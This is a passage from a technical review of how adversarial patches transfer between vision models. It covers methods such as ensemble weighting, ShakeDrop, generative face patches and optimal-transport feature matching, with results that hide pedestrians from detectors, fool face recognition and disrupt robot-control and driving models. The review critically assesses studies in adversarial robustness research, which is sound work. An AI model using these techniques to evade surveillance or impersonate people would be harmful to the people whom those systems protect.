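A year before that matrix, Liu and colleagues reported in *DPATCH* that patches transferred almost perfectly between YOLO and Faster R-CNN in both directions. A patch made on YOLO lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.10 to 1.72, and a patch made on Faster R-CNN lowered YOLO's from 65.70 to 0.02. Both lowered scores are about as low as the white-box results in the same study.

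Patch size does not explain the disagreement with Wu and colleagues, because the smaller patch had the larger effect. The DPATCH pattern was a square of at most 40 by 40 pixels, usually in the top left corner of the image, while Wu and colleagues covered much of each person's torso. The lack of a control patch for DPATCH is also less serious than usual, because a small square in the corner hides few objects.

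Shared training data helps to explain the DPATCH result, but not the difference between the studies. Liu and colleagues used detectors trained on Pascal VOC, a set of photos with 20 object classes, and optimised most of their patches on the same set. A patch optimised on COCO, a larger set of everyday scenes, lowered the mAP of the two detectors only to 28.00 and 24.34. In this experiment, changing the images weakened the patch more than changing the architecture did. The detectors and patches in Wu and colleagues' matrix also shared their data, but the patches did not transfer equally in both directions.

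The training objective is a more likely explanation. Wu and colleagues trained their patches to lower the scores of all the boxes around a person, while Liu and colleagues trained DPATCH to look like the only object in the image. Liu and colleagues found that the candidate regions of both YOLO and Faster R-CNN gathered at the patch. Faster R-CNN passes only its highest-scoring regions to its second stage, so a patch that fills this list could keep real objects from reaching that stage. Neither study tried the other's objective on its own detectors, so this remains a hypothesis.

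The DPATCH figures also warrant caution. The result depended strongly on the class the patch imitated. Faster R-CNN scored 0.38 mAP with a "cow" patch and 33.50 with a "boat" patch, both after 200,000 steps. The paper also gives an mAP of 0.00 for YOLO under its own untargeted patch, although the scores for the 20 classes average about 3.4.

*AdvSerial* (2026) tested seven earlier patches made on YOLOv2 to hide people. They caused YOLOv2 to miss the person in 40% to 69% of images, but Faster R-CNN in only 20% to 30%. White, grey and random control patches caused misses in 13% to 17% of images with YOLOv2 and about 6% with Faster R-CNN. The YOLO patches therefore transferred to Faster R-CNN, but much less well than in the 2019 matrix. Part of the difference between the two studies may come from the measure, since the 2019 matrix used average precision, which can fall even when the detector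 still finds the person.

*AdvSerial* reports two figures that are hard to reconcile for its own patch, a texture that covers about 85% of the body. In one comparison, the YOLOv2 version has a 79% success rate on Faster R-CNN, but in the study's transfer matrix, all its YOLO patches score between 3.81% and 29.90%. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), which uses a method designed for transfer, reports strong results in both directions. Together, these results suggest that patches can transfer between the two families, but that neither direction is consistently easier across studies.

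### Which detectors make the best surrogates?

The matrices above cover only a few detectors, most of them old. In 2024, Bayer and colleagues tested 28 real-time detectors: versions of YOLOv7 to YOLOv10, YOLO-NAS and the transformer-based RT-DETR. They optimised ten patches on each detector, 280 in total, to lower the highest score it gave to any box, using INRIA Person, a small collection of photos of people. They placed each patch at the centre of every person, with sides three-quarters as long as the shorter side of the person's box, and measured the drop in mAP on INRIA's test photos and on COCO.

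Patches caused considerable damage even to detectors of a different architecture. The larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 networks were the best surrogates. YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR and the two smallest YOLOv8 networks were by far the worst. Within a family, larger networks usually produced more transferable patches, but size predicted transferability less reliably between families.

The large YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 networks were good surrogates, but they were also among the most resistant to patches from other families. By contrast, patches from almost every other family damaged YOLO-NAS more than its own patches did. White-box access to a network therefore has limited value if the optimisation works badly on that network.

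The advantage of larger surrogates seems to conflict with Demontis and colleagues' finding that simpler models usually make better surrogates because their losses are smoother. The two results may be compatible, since Bayer and colleagues did not measure how smooth their detectors' losses were. Larger YOLO networks also differ from smaller ones in accuracy, so size itself may not explain the advantage.

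The group looked for visible differences between good and bad patches. Patches from the same network tended to look alike, and those from RT-DETR and a small YOLOv8 network formed clusters away from the rest. The patches from these two networks had about the same overall balance of red, green and blue as the others, but differed somewhat in hue and saturation. Poor transfer therefore seems to depend more on a patch's pattern than on its colours.

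The surrogates ranked in much the same order on both sets of photos. The drops were generally larger on COCO, but random noise patches also caused a larger drop there, and they had almost no effect on INRIA. Some of the extra damage on COCO must therefore come from covering people in more complicated scenes.

All 28 detectors were trained on COCO, so the experiment tests whether patches transfer to an unknown architecture, but not to a detector trained on different images. Bayer and colleagues cite an earlier study of detectors in which attacks transferred better between networks whose training data overlapped more.

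In a follow-up paper, *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) made patches on one YOLOv10 network and tested them on 21 detectors from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12. They call this a grey-box test because the networks share their training data. They also trained the surrogate to resist patches, and new patches made on this hardened version did more damage to the 21 ordinary detectors than patches from the original surrogate. More rounds of hardening did not reliably improve transfer, and in some set-ups they reduced it. For detectors, this gives some support to the disputed claim that adversarially trained surrogates improve transfer.

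Patches trained on YOLOv2, a detector from 2017, generally transfer poorly to current detectors. *AdvSerial* reports that small versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12 still detected at least 92% of people when tested against most of the older YOLOv2 patches. The study's own YOLOv2 patch reduced detection to 63.81% for YOLOv8 and 67.05% for YOLOv10, but only to 92.38% for YOLOv12, a 2025 design whose backbone uses attention.

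### Between CNNs and transformers

*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) found that patches did not transfer between ResNet CNNs and DeiT, a family of vision transformers. But each patch was made for a single image and hardly worked on other images either. A universal patch, which is made to work on many images, is a fairer test because it cannot depend on the details of one photo.

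In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested ten universal patches that other researchers had optimised on three old CNNs: AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. The patches greatly reduced the accuracy of CNNs not used in the optimisation. VGG-16 fell from 78.30% to 46.45%, and ResNet-50 from 82.70% to 60.85%. The transformers were almost unaffected, with ViT-B/16 falling from 85.10% to 82.68% and Swin-Tiny from 85.74% to 83.71%. There was no control patch, so even these drops of about 2 points may come from the patch covering part of the object.

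The contrast is large, but it may not be entirely due to the architecture. Labarbarie and colleagues found that CNNs trained with older methods were more vulnerable to every type of patch, and Kumar and Agarwal did not test a recent CNN such as ConvNeXt. Kumar and Agarwal also did not test patches made on a transformer. Labarbarie and colleagues' Swin patches did poorly on EfficientNets, which suggests that transfer from transformers to CNNs is weak too.

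*Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025) appears to show the opposite, but its results seem to be white-box. It reports that patches transferred from CNNs to four transformers, with success rates from 40.04% to 99.97% at making them miss a person. However, it lists a different number of optimisation steps for each transformer, which suggests that the researchers used a method developed for CNNs to optimise a new patch on each target. The patches also covered 30% to 60% of the image, and there was no control to show how much of the effect came from hiding the person.

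Studies disagree on how well patches made on detectors with transformer components transfer. In *AdvSerial*, patches made on Deformable DETR succeeded against YOLO detectors in about 74% of cases, while YOLO patches succeeded against Deformable DETR in 16.19% to 61.90%. But in Bayer and colleagues' matrix, RT-DETR was one of the worst surrogates. Deformable DETR has a ResNet-50 before its transformer layers, so a patch made on it can still exploit features typical of CNNs. The two studies also used different objectives and very different patch sizes, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

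Transfer can also fail between CNNs. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested six CNNs and one transformer on segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. Patches made on one network transferred poorly to the others and sometimes had no effect. The same patches still worked on the network they were made on when tested with new images from other cities, with different light and viewing angles.

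### From one task to another

Transfer between classes of object is a modest form of transfer. Wu and colleagues made patches to hide people, horses and buses, and tested each on all 20 classes of Pascal VOC. The person patch impaired detection more than a grey patch did on every class. It also hid horses better than the horse patch did. The detector's average precision on horses was 8.3 with the person patch, 22.7 with the grey patch and 27.9 with the horse patch, so the horse patch hid horses less well than plain grey.

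Transfer from classifiers to detectors is much weaker, as the toaster patch's failure on Faster R-CNN suggested. Kumar and Agarwal tested the ten patches from the three old CNNs on newer detectors, both alone and combined with the kind of random noise that occurs naturally in images. The scores are mAP on COCO.

| Detector | No patch | Patch | Patch and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.88 | 33.62 | 20.89 |
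| YOLOv8 | 36.69 | 33.41 | 15.87 |
| YOLOv9 | 51.87 | 47.49 | 34.70 |
| YOLOv10 | 38.22 | 35.20 | 19.35 |
| YOLOv11 | 45.66 | 41.51 | 25.54 |

The patches alone lowered each detector's score by 3 to 4.4 points, or 8% to 9%. Covering parts of objects could cause a drop of that size. In Bayer and colleagues' 2026 experiment, plain grey patches lowered a YOLOv10 network's score for detecting people from 59 to 52, although every grey patch applied to a person covered that person.

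Kumar and Agarwal interpret the larger drop in the last column as evidence that the combined attack transfers to detectors. To support this, they would need a column for noise without a patch. If the effects of patch and noise add up, noise alone would leave YOLOv8 at 15.87 + 3.28 = 19.15. If noise alone left it at 30, the patch would do far more harm in noisy images than in clean ones. The published figures are consistent with both possibilities.

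For classifiers, the study also reports a success rate, which helps separate the effect of the patches from that of the noise. This rate is so much lower than the loss of accuracy that it evidently counts only the class that each patch was designed to produce. Noise alone is unlikely to produce that class often. On VGG-16, adding Gaussian noise raised the rate from 11.74% to 39.43%, so noise probably did strengthen the patches on CNNs. On ViT-B/16, patch and impulse noise (scattered black and white pixels) together reduced accuracy by 22 points, but the success rate was only 5.70%, so the noise probably caused most of those errors. No comparable rate is available for the detectors, so only the small drop in the "Patch" column can count as evidence of transfer from classification to detection, and even that needs a control.

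### Vision-language and robot-control models

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. They usually contain a vision encoder, a network that turns the image into features for the language model. Two models with the same encoder may therefore share weaknesses even if they otherwise differ.

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) made a patch against each of three driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, and tested it on the other two. The mean transfer rate was 0.815. Patches from LeapVAD transferred best (0.882) and those from OmniDrive worst (0.772). Dolphins and LeapVAD both use encoders based on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and patches transferred better between these two. The study links transfer to the similarity of the encoders. This is plausible, but only one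 pair of the models had similar encoders. The tests covered only two situations, a pedestrian crossing and a motorway.

Robot-control models allow a clearer comparison of related and unrelated networks. *When Robots Obey the Patch* used OpenVLA as the surrogate model and measured how often a simulated robot completed its tasks. The patch covered 5% of the camera image. The researchers made one version on a surrogate trained in the simulator and another on one trained on recordings of real robots.

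| Target | No patch | Patch from simulator-trained surrogate | Patch from real-data surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (white-box) | 76.5% | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| OpenVLA-oft-w, fine-tuned on all four groups of tasks | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-oft, fine-tuned separately on each group | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0, a different design | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

The first three rows concern OpenVLA and models further trained from it. π0 has a different backbone, different training data and a different component for generating movements. The patch from the simulator-trained surrogate lowered its performance by only 6 percentage points. A patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's by 4.8 points, but the study did not report a noise patch on π0, so it is unclear how much of the 6-point drop came from optimising the patch. An attacker who guesses the right model family can do severe damage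 without knowing the target's final weights, but this experiment gives little reason to expect the same from a patch made on an unrelated model.

Patch size strongly affected transfer, even between related models. With patches made using the real-data surrogate, the separately fine-tuned models' success rate was 79.75% when the patch covered 3% of the image, 61.5% at 5%, 39.0% at 7% and 20.75% at 10%. Two studies that use different patch sizes can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether patches transfer between the same two architectures.

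## How is a patch made to transfer to unknown networks?

A patch optimised on a single network tends to overfit to that network. To prevent this, researchers have changed the number of networks used for optimisation (the surrogates), the random variation between optimisation steps, the patterns that the optimisation may produce, and the loss. Most of these changes improved transfer in tests run by the researchers who proposed them. But many of the "unseen" targets in those tests are other versions of a surrogate's design, and success on them is weak evidence that a patch will transfer to a new architecture.

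In *AdvSerial*'s transfer tests, a patch made on YOLOv5 succeeded against YOLOv2, a network from the same family, in 87.05% of attempts. All the YOLO patches did far worse against Faster R-CNN. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), which tested 60 networks with noise rather than patches, also found more transfer between networks that shared a backbone or training data.

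### Optimising on several networks at once

Brown and colleagues already made their transfer patch on four classifiers together, a technique called an ensemble attack. The program runs each patched image through $M$ surrogates, computes a loss for each, and minimises the weighted sum:

$$\hat p = \arg\min_p \sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m\,L_m(p)$$

Here $L_m(p)$ is the average loss on surrogate $m$ over images and transformations, and a lower loss means a more successful attack. The weight $\alpha_m$ determines how much that surrogate influences the patch.

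The surrogates need to differ from one another. In the earlier example with four inputs, an attacker who had only the surrogate with weights (3, −2, 1, 0.5) wrongly raised the third input and gained $3e$ on the target instead of the possible $5e$. If the attacker adds a second surrogate with weights (2, −3, −2, 1), the average weights become (2.5, −2.5, −0.5, 0.75), so the attacker lowers the third input and gains the full $5e$. A near-copy of the first surrogate, with weights (3, −2, 0.5, 0.5), would leave the third average positive, so the attacker would still raise the third input and gain only $3e$.

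The same limit applies to real networks. Labarbarie and colleagues made patches on up to four older CNNs (three ResNets and a DenseNet), but the extra surrogates did not significantly improve transfer to ConvNeXt or Swin. *CAAP* (2026), a study of palmprint recognition, made patches on six surrogates and tested them on a seventh network. With a standard attack, the success rate still ranged from 7.17% to 62.41%, depending on the target network.

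With plain averaging, a step can also help a lot on one surrogate while doing harm on another. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats each network's loss as a bowl whose lowest point is the best attack on that network. An attack should transfer well if it lies where the bowls are shallow and their lowest points are close together. The paper's Common Weakness Attack is designed to find such a place. In each round, the program first moves the patch slightly in the direction that weakens the attack, which favours patterns that survive small changes. It then updates the patch on one surrogate after another, with all gradients scaled to the same length, and moves along the total change. Chen and colleagues prove that these successive updates favour directions in which the surrogates' gradients agree.

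The table gives each detector's mean average precision (mAP) on the INRIA dataset against patches meant to hide people, so a lower score is better for the attacker. The sibling column averages the scores of four YOLO detectors that were not surrogates. Faster R-CNN and SSD have different architectures from the surrogates, though SSD is a one-stage detector like YOLO.

| How the patch was made | YOLO siblings | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
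|---|---|---|---|
| On YOLOv3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 58.1 |
| On YOLOv5 | 43.0 | 37.9 | 37.0 |
| On both, averaged losses | 38.8 | 34.4 | 35.0 |
| On both, Common Weakness Attack | 8.6 | 14.4 | 25.6 |

Averaging two surrogates was only slightly better than using YOLOv5 alone, while the Common Weakness Attack was much more effective. Some of that gain probably came from better optimisation rather than from agreement between networks. Even on YOLOv5, where transfer was not needed, the attack lowered the score to 2.06, compared with 7.98 for the patch made on YOLOv5 alone.

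#### How to set the weights

Another alternative to plain averaging is to adjust the weights $\alpha_m$ during the optimisation. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, do this in a method called AdvAD. After each step, the program lowers each weight by an amount proportional to that surrogate's loss, then rescales the weights. This shifts influence towards the surrogate that the patch already fools, so that a stubborn one does not dominate. Tan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DOEPatch*, do the opposite and give more weight to the surrogate that the patch fools least:

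$$\min_p\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m L_m(p)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(w_m-\frac1M\Big)^2$$

The weights $w_m$ sum to 1. Setting $\gamma=0$ optimises the patch for the worst case, and a very large $\gamma$ gives plain averaging. Suppose two surrogates start with weights of 0.5 each and have losses of 0.6 and 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, AdvAD's rule changes the weights to about 0.48 and 0.52, while Tan and colleagues' rule changes them to 0.52 and 0.48.

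In AdvAD's ablation, the weighting rule seems to make little difference. With fixed weights, mAP on COCO rose from 23.61 to 23.90 on YOLOv5, from 29.27 to 29.66 on Faster R-CNN and from 32.08 to 32.18 on SSD. Differences this small could be due to chance, although Zhu and colleagues call the weighting important.

AdvAD used YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates, so SSD was the only unseen detector, though its architecture does differ from theirs. On COCO, SSD scored 56.89 with a grey patch and 37.47 with AdvPatch, a 2019 method for hiding people from detectors, optimised here on YOLOv5 alone. AdvAD lowered SSD's score by a further 5.4 points on COCO and 2.5 points on Pascal VOC. The study's averages over all three detectors favour AdvAD because the rival patches were not optimised on Faster R-CNN.

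Other parts of the ablation make it hard to tell what helped on SSD. AdvAD's loss multiplies the average objectness score by a classification term. Without that term, the patch worked better on SSD, lowering its mAP to 30.29. Using SSD as a third surrogate lowered it only to 30.65. Zhu and colleagues also photographed printed patches indoors and outdoors. They describe the success rates as high but give only example images, not numbers.

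Tan and colleagues' patches transferred better to another YOLO version than to a detector with another backbone. A patch made on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 lowered the average precision for people by 50.55 points on YOLOv4, but by only 18.55 points on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. A patch made on YOLOv3 and a Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone lowered it by 17.05 points on the ResNet-50 version, so including a surrogate that differed from the target only in its backbone evidently did not help much.

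### Varying the images, the surrogate and the patch

Suitable surrogates can be hard to find, so Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, tried to get the benefits of an ensemble from a single detector. They compare making a patch to training a network, with the images and surrogates together serving as the training data, and adapt a standard result from learning theory:

$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\log c+\log(1/\sigma)}{N}}$$

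For a patch, $R$ is the expected loss on new images and networks, $\hat R$ is the loss during optimisation, $N$ is the number of training cases and $c$ measures how complex the patch may be. The bound holds with probability $1-\sigma$. Quadrupling $N$ halves the last term, and a simpler patch also reduces it. But the bound assumes that the unknown network comes from the same pool as the training cases. A pool of random variants of one YOLO detector does not include Faster R-CNN, so the bound motivates the method but does not guarantee transfer.

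To increase the number of cases, T-SEA slightly crops, rotates and recolours the training images. It also varies the surrogate with a technique called ShakeDrop. Many CNNs consist of blocks that add a correction $F(z)$ to their input $z$. ShakeDrop changes the output to

$$z' = z + k\,F(z)$$

where $k$ is 1 half of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 2. If $z$ is 1.0 and $F(z)$ is 0.4, the normal output is 1.4, but with $k=0.5$ it is 1.2. Each step thus uses a slightly different network, and the patch cannot rely on one exact set of responses. To limit the patch's complexity, the program usually covers a random square of it with grey, with sides 40% as long as the patch's own. This forces the optimisation to spread the effect over the whole patch.

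The gains were large on INRIA, where Huang and colleagues scored each detector against its own output on unpatched images, so a patch with no effect would leave the mAP at 100. With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, AdvPatch lowered the mAP to an average of 34.9 on five other YOLO detectors, 39.3 on Faster R-CNN and 41.3 on SSD. T-SEA lowered these scores to 5.4, 16.4 and 20.6. A grey patch left them all above 60.

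Most of this improvement came from two adjustments that Huang and colleagues made to AdvPatch before adding any variation. They changed when the step size shrinks, and they used smaller patches during the optimisation, which encourages large patterns that survive rescaling. These adjustments lowered the average over the seven unseen detectors from 36.46 to 16.59. Adding variation lowered it further to 9.16, which is about a quarter of the total reduction.

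A separate ablation used YOLOv5 as the surrogate. Average mAP on the unseen detectors started at 48.25. Varying the images lowered it to 42.42, ShakeDrop to 39.40 and covering part of the patch to 32.54. All three together lowered it to 19.59. The study labels the starting point as its adjusted baseline, but its figures are identical to those of the original AdvPatch, so the combined gain may include the effect of the two adjustments.

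The choice of surrogate mattered even more than the method. T-SEA's average on unseen detectors ranged from 9.16 with YOLOv2 as the surrogate to 47.93 with a small version of YOLOv3. Plain AdvPatch trained on YOLOv2 did better than T-SEA trained on the small YOLOv3.

Cao and colleagues describe T-SEA as the state of the art for transfer from a single detector, but an independent comparison by Zhu and colleagues did not reproduce its advantage. They tested patches made on YOLOv5, and T-SEA did slightly less damage than AdvPatch to SSD (40.06 against 37.47, where lower scores mean more damage) and Faster R-CNN (34.41 against 33.57). In Huang and colleagues' own test on COCO photos of people, T-SEA had been well ahead, averaging 38.87 on unseen detectors against 52.54. The results may differ because Zhu and colleagues measured mAP over all classes, while T-SEA's patch was optimised to hide people.

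T-SEA's targets included no transformers, and Huang and colleagues note that ShakeDrop cannot be applied directly to transformers. Their only physical test was a demonstration in which YOLOv5 and SSD missed a person holding an iPad that displayed the patch.

### Restricting the patch to face-like patterns

Some of the clearest evidence that patches overfit to the surrogate comes from face recognition. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021) first optimised the pixels of an eyeglass-shaped patch with techniques that help adversarial noise transfer. The starting point strongly affected the result, even though a perfect optimiser would reach the same solution from anywhere. As they allowed larger changes to each pixel, success on unseen recognisers rose until the limit was about 40 of the 255 colour levels,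 then fell. A looser limit only adds possible patches, so the fall means the optimisation was choosing patterns that suited the surrogate and not the targets.

Their method, GenAP, allows only patterns that a generative model can produce. The model, StyleGAN2, has learned from photos of faces to turn a list of numbers $s$ into a picture $h(s)$ of a face. Different numbers give different eyes or eyebrows. The program adjusts $s$ instead of the pixels and pastes the eyeglass-shaped part of the resulting picture onto the attacker's photo $x_s$. To impersonate the person in photo $x_t$, it solves

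$$\min_s \|g(x)-g(x_t)\|^2,\qquad x=(1-M)\odot x_s+M\odot h(s)$$

where $g$ is the surrogate's list of features for a face and $M$ is the mask. To evade recognition, the program instead increases the distance from another photo of the attacker. Xiao and colleagues expected different recognisers to respond to facial features in more similar ways than to arbitrary patterns.

The table shows how often digital patches made on one face recogniser, ArcFace, led to impersonation on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality face photos. As a control, the researchers replaced the patch with the same region of the impersonated person's real face.

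| Patch | ArcFace (white-box) | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other person's real face region | 47.25% | 37.00% | 30.00% |
| Optimised pixels, starting from the attacker's face | 100% | 36.75% | 27.25% |
| Optimised pixels, starting from the other person's face | 100% | 49.75% | 34.25% |
| Generative model trained on cars | 98.50% | 9.50% | 10.75% |
| Generative model trained on faces | 100% | 58.25% | 46.25% |

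Optimising the pixels from the attacker's face gave a perfect white-box result but transferred no better than simple pasting. The car model also did well on the surrogate but failed on both targets. Restricting the patch is therefore not enough to make it transfer. The permitted patterns must also be relevant to the task and varied enough. When the program could adjust only StyleGAN2's most basic list of numbers, impersonation succeeded in just 41.75% of attempts on ArcFace itself.

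GenAP's advantage depended on the surrogate. Impersonation with patches made on FaceNet succeeded on ArcFace in 27.50% of attempts, well below the 47.25% for pasting the real face region. CosFace and FaceNet were not used to make the patches made on ArcFace, but all three recognisers are CNNs, so the study does not test transfer to a transformer. Xiao and colleagues also sent digital images to two commercial face-comparison services. The ArcFace patches evaded recognition in 79.75% and 99.00% of attempts, but impersonation succeeded in only 34.25% and 17.00%. *SAP-DIFF* (2025) later used diffusion models to make face patches, and it relies on queries to the target.

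In a physical test, one volunteer wore printed glasses designed to impersonate three other people. GenAP produced higher similarity scores between the volunteer and the other person than optimised pixels did in five of six combinations of person and recogniser. Xiao and colleagues report the similarity scores, but not how often the recogniser would have accepted the volunteer as the other person.

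### Matching the features of a whole class

Labarbarie and colleagues changed the objective used to optimise the patch. An image classifier has an encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, and a final layer, which divides the space of features into classes. Brown and colleagues' objective pushes patched images across the surrogate's boundary between two classes. An earlier feature-based method moves the features of all patched images towards those of one real photo, but a poor choice of photo can make the attack fail. With a small Swin network as the surrogate, three randomly chosen photos gave average success rates of 0.11%, 1.72% and 8.30%.

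Their own method uses optimal transport, a theory of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. The patch has to make the features of many patched images, taken together, resemble those of many real photos of the chosen class. For $n$ patched images with features $u_i$ and $n$ real photos with features $v_j$, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance is

$$W_2^2=\min_{\pi}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|u_i-v_{\pi(i)}\|^2$$

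where $\pi$ is a way of pairing each patched image with a different photo. The program minimises this distance over random positions and transformations, plus a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

Suppose each image has a single feature. Three patched images have the values 1, 2 and 6, and three photos of birdhouses have 4, 5 and 9. Pairing 1 with 4, 2 with 5 and 6 with 9 gives the smallest average squared difference, so the distance is (9 + 9 + 9)/3 = 9. If the patch raises every value by 3, the distance becomes zero and the optimisation is complete. A method that moves every image towards one point, such as the birdhouse average of 6, would still have a loss of (4 + 1 + 9)/3, or about 4.7, and would keep moving the values closer together. If a higher value always meant a higher score for "birdhouse", a method that maximises the score would push the values beyond 9,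 where there are no real birdhouses.

Real features have hundreds of dimensions, so finding the best pairing takes a lot of computation. A variant called the sliced Wasserstein distance projects the features onto 500 random lines. On each line, sorting both sets of values is enough to find the best pairing. Patches made with the exact and sliced versions transferred about equally well.

The tests used nine target classes and patches covering roughly 10% to 16% of the image. The table gives the percentage of images that received the chosen label. An asterisk marks attacked networks from the same family as the surrogate.

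| Objective and surrogate family | Older CNNs | EfficientNet | ConvNeXt | DeiT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class score, EfficientNet | 37.3 | 29.9* | 2.2 | 8.9 | 4.3 |
| Optimal transport, EfficientNet | 35.1 | 32.0* | 2.3 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Class score, Swin | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 6.2* |
| Optimal transport, Swin | 20.6 | 8.1 | 17.7 | 13.6 | 49.1* |

Optimal transport made patches trained on Swin networks more successful against every network family, including CNNs and another kind of transformer. This is good evidence of transfer to new architectures, although other Swin networks were still much easier targets. Optimal transport made almost no difference to patches trained on EfficientNets. Its benefit therefore depends on the surrogate, and an attacker who has only EfficientNets would gain little.

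Labarbarie and colleagues tested whether the older objective overfits to class boundaries by keeping the encoder of a Swin network and training a new final layer, which was equally accurate. Patches optimised to cross the old boundaries lost nearly half their success, while the optimal-transport patches lost almost none. The choice of layers also mattered. Matching features in the encoder's last layer gave an average success rate of 21.14%. Adding a slightly earlier layer raised it to 23.47%, but adding a much earlier one as well lowered it to 14.66%. The attack also needs a collection of photos of the chosen class, and patches made with fewer photos transferred less well.

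The optimal-transport patches kept their advantage when printed. The researchers filmed printed patches while moving them around a banana, a cup and a keyboard. The optimal-transport patches produced the chosen label in 29.3% of cases with the exact distance and 23.4% with the sliced one. The method that aims at a single photo reached 9.3%, and all the others stayed below 2%. In another test, with the patch beside a cup, turning it by 45 degrees cut the exact version's success rate from 14.8% to about 7%.

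*When Robots Obey the Patch* also optimises a patch on internal features, but rewards any large change in them and does not aim at a particular class.

### One patch for CNNs and transformers

Patches for segmentation had transferred poorly in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*. Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *OmniPatch*, tried to improve on this with one surrogate of each kind, the CNN PIDNet-S and the transformer SegFormer. They used street photos from the Cityscapes dataset and a patch that covered 1.9% of the image. The method has three stages:

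1. The program finds the class about which SegFormer is least certain, which is "pole", and places the patch at an especially uncertain position close to a pole.
2. It optimises the patch on SegFormer alone, on the theory that transformers are easier to disturb.
3. It continues on both surrogates, with extra weight on the pixels whose classification the patch affects most. An additional term, $-\cos(g_{\text{SegFormer}},\,g_{\text{PIDNet-S}})$, rewards agreement between the two gradients.

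The second stage is meant to focus on pixels that SegFormer classifies correctly. The published setting appears to do the reverse, giving these pixels a weight of 0.3 and misclassified pixels a weight of 0.7.

The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the prediction and the truth overlap divided by the total area they cover, calculated for each class and then averaged over classes. The table gives it as a percentage.

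| Network | Relation to the surrogates | Random patch | OmniPatch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-S | Surrogate | 86.5 | 73.0 | 13.5 |
| SegFormer | Surrogate | 74.3 | 67.8 | 6.5 |
| PIDNet-M | Sibling | 86.2 | 73.9 | 12.3 |
| PIDNet-L | Sibling | 90.0 | 75.3 | 14.7 |
| BiSeNetV1 | New CNN | 70.6 | 64.1 | 6.5 |
| BiSeNetV2 | New CNN | 68.5 | 60.4 | 8.1 |

The patch damaged the larger PIDNets about as much as the surrogate PIDNet-S, but the two new CNNs only about half as much. That is still an improvement, since an earlier patch made on PIDNet-S had done no more harm to the BiSeNets than a random one. The study presents OmniPatch as a patch that generalises across CNNs and transformers, but the only transformer it tested was a surrogate. SegFormer was also among the least affected networks, which does not support the idea that transformers are easier to disturb. (Its input images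 were smaller, however, so the comparison is imperfect.)

Position contributed more than any other component in the ablations. At random positions, the patch did about 2.8 points less damage to each BiSeNet, and 6.5 and 8.5 points less to the two related PIDNets. Without the gradient term, it did 2.2 to 3.4 points less damage to these four networks. Aggarwal and colleagues do not say whether the random control patch was also placed near poles. If it was not, some of the difference in the table may come from covering or disturbing an area that was already hard to classify. They did no physical tests.

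### Attacking several stages of a pedestrian detector

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* proposes a method called TriPatch, which uses one surrogate but attacks several parts of the detector's output. The reasoning is that if a patch affects only the confidence scores, accurate boxes may still let the detector recover the person. The loss is

$$L=\lambda_1L_{\text{det}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{IoU}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{NMS}}+\lambda_4L_{\text{app}}$$

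Minimising $L_{\text{det}}$ lowers the confidence of boxes labelled "person", and minimising $L_{\text{IoU}}$ moves confident boxes away from the real person. $L_{\text{NMS}}$ penalises overlap between the most confident boxes, while $L_{\text{app}}$ keeps the patch smooth and its colours printable.

$L_{\text{NMS}}$ pushes boxes apart. Non-maximum suppression removes boxes that overlap, so this should let more of them survive, although the study argues that it makes them eliminate each other. The term can still help to hide a person by lowering the boxes' confidence. It may also lower mAP by scattering inaccurate boxes around a person the detector has still found, which is the problem Cao and colleagues identified with mAP.

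The transfer tests covered seven YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN, on INRIA and COCO, so most of the unseen targets were from the same family as the surrogate. When patches were transferred between YOLO and Faster R-CNN on INRIA, mAP fell to 1.15–36.86 in one direction and 32.21–44.25 in the other. It is unclear which direction was easier, because the table's headings and the text conflict on which axis shows the surrogate. The tests also had no control patch.

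These results do not show that the three-part loss improves transfer. The comparison with earlier methods uses TriPatch's white-box scores, such as 0.89 on YOLOv2 and 28.40 on Faster R-CNN, and the ablations measure only damage to YOLOv5. A test of transfer would make patches with and without the extra terms and compare their effects on a Faster R-CNN that was not used to make them.

For the physical tests, volunteers wore printed patches 24 centimetres square and stood 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it or turned 30 degrees to either side. The researchers ran 20 trials for each combination and report that the patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres. All of these distances are short for a surveillance camera or a car. The researchers do not identify the detector they used, so the trials are evidence that the patch still works when printed, but not that a printed patch transfers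 to an unknown network.

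## How is a patch made by querying an unknown network?

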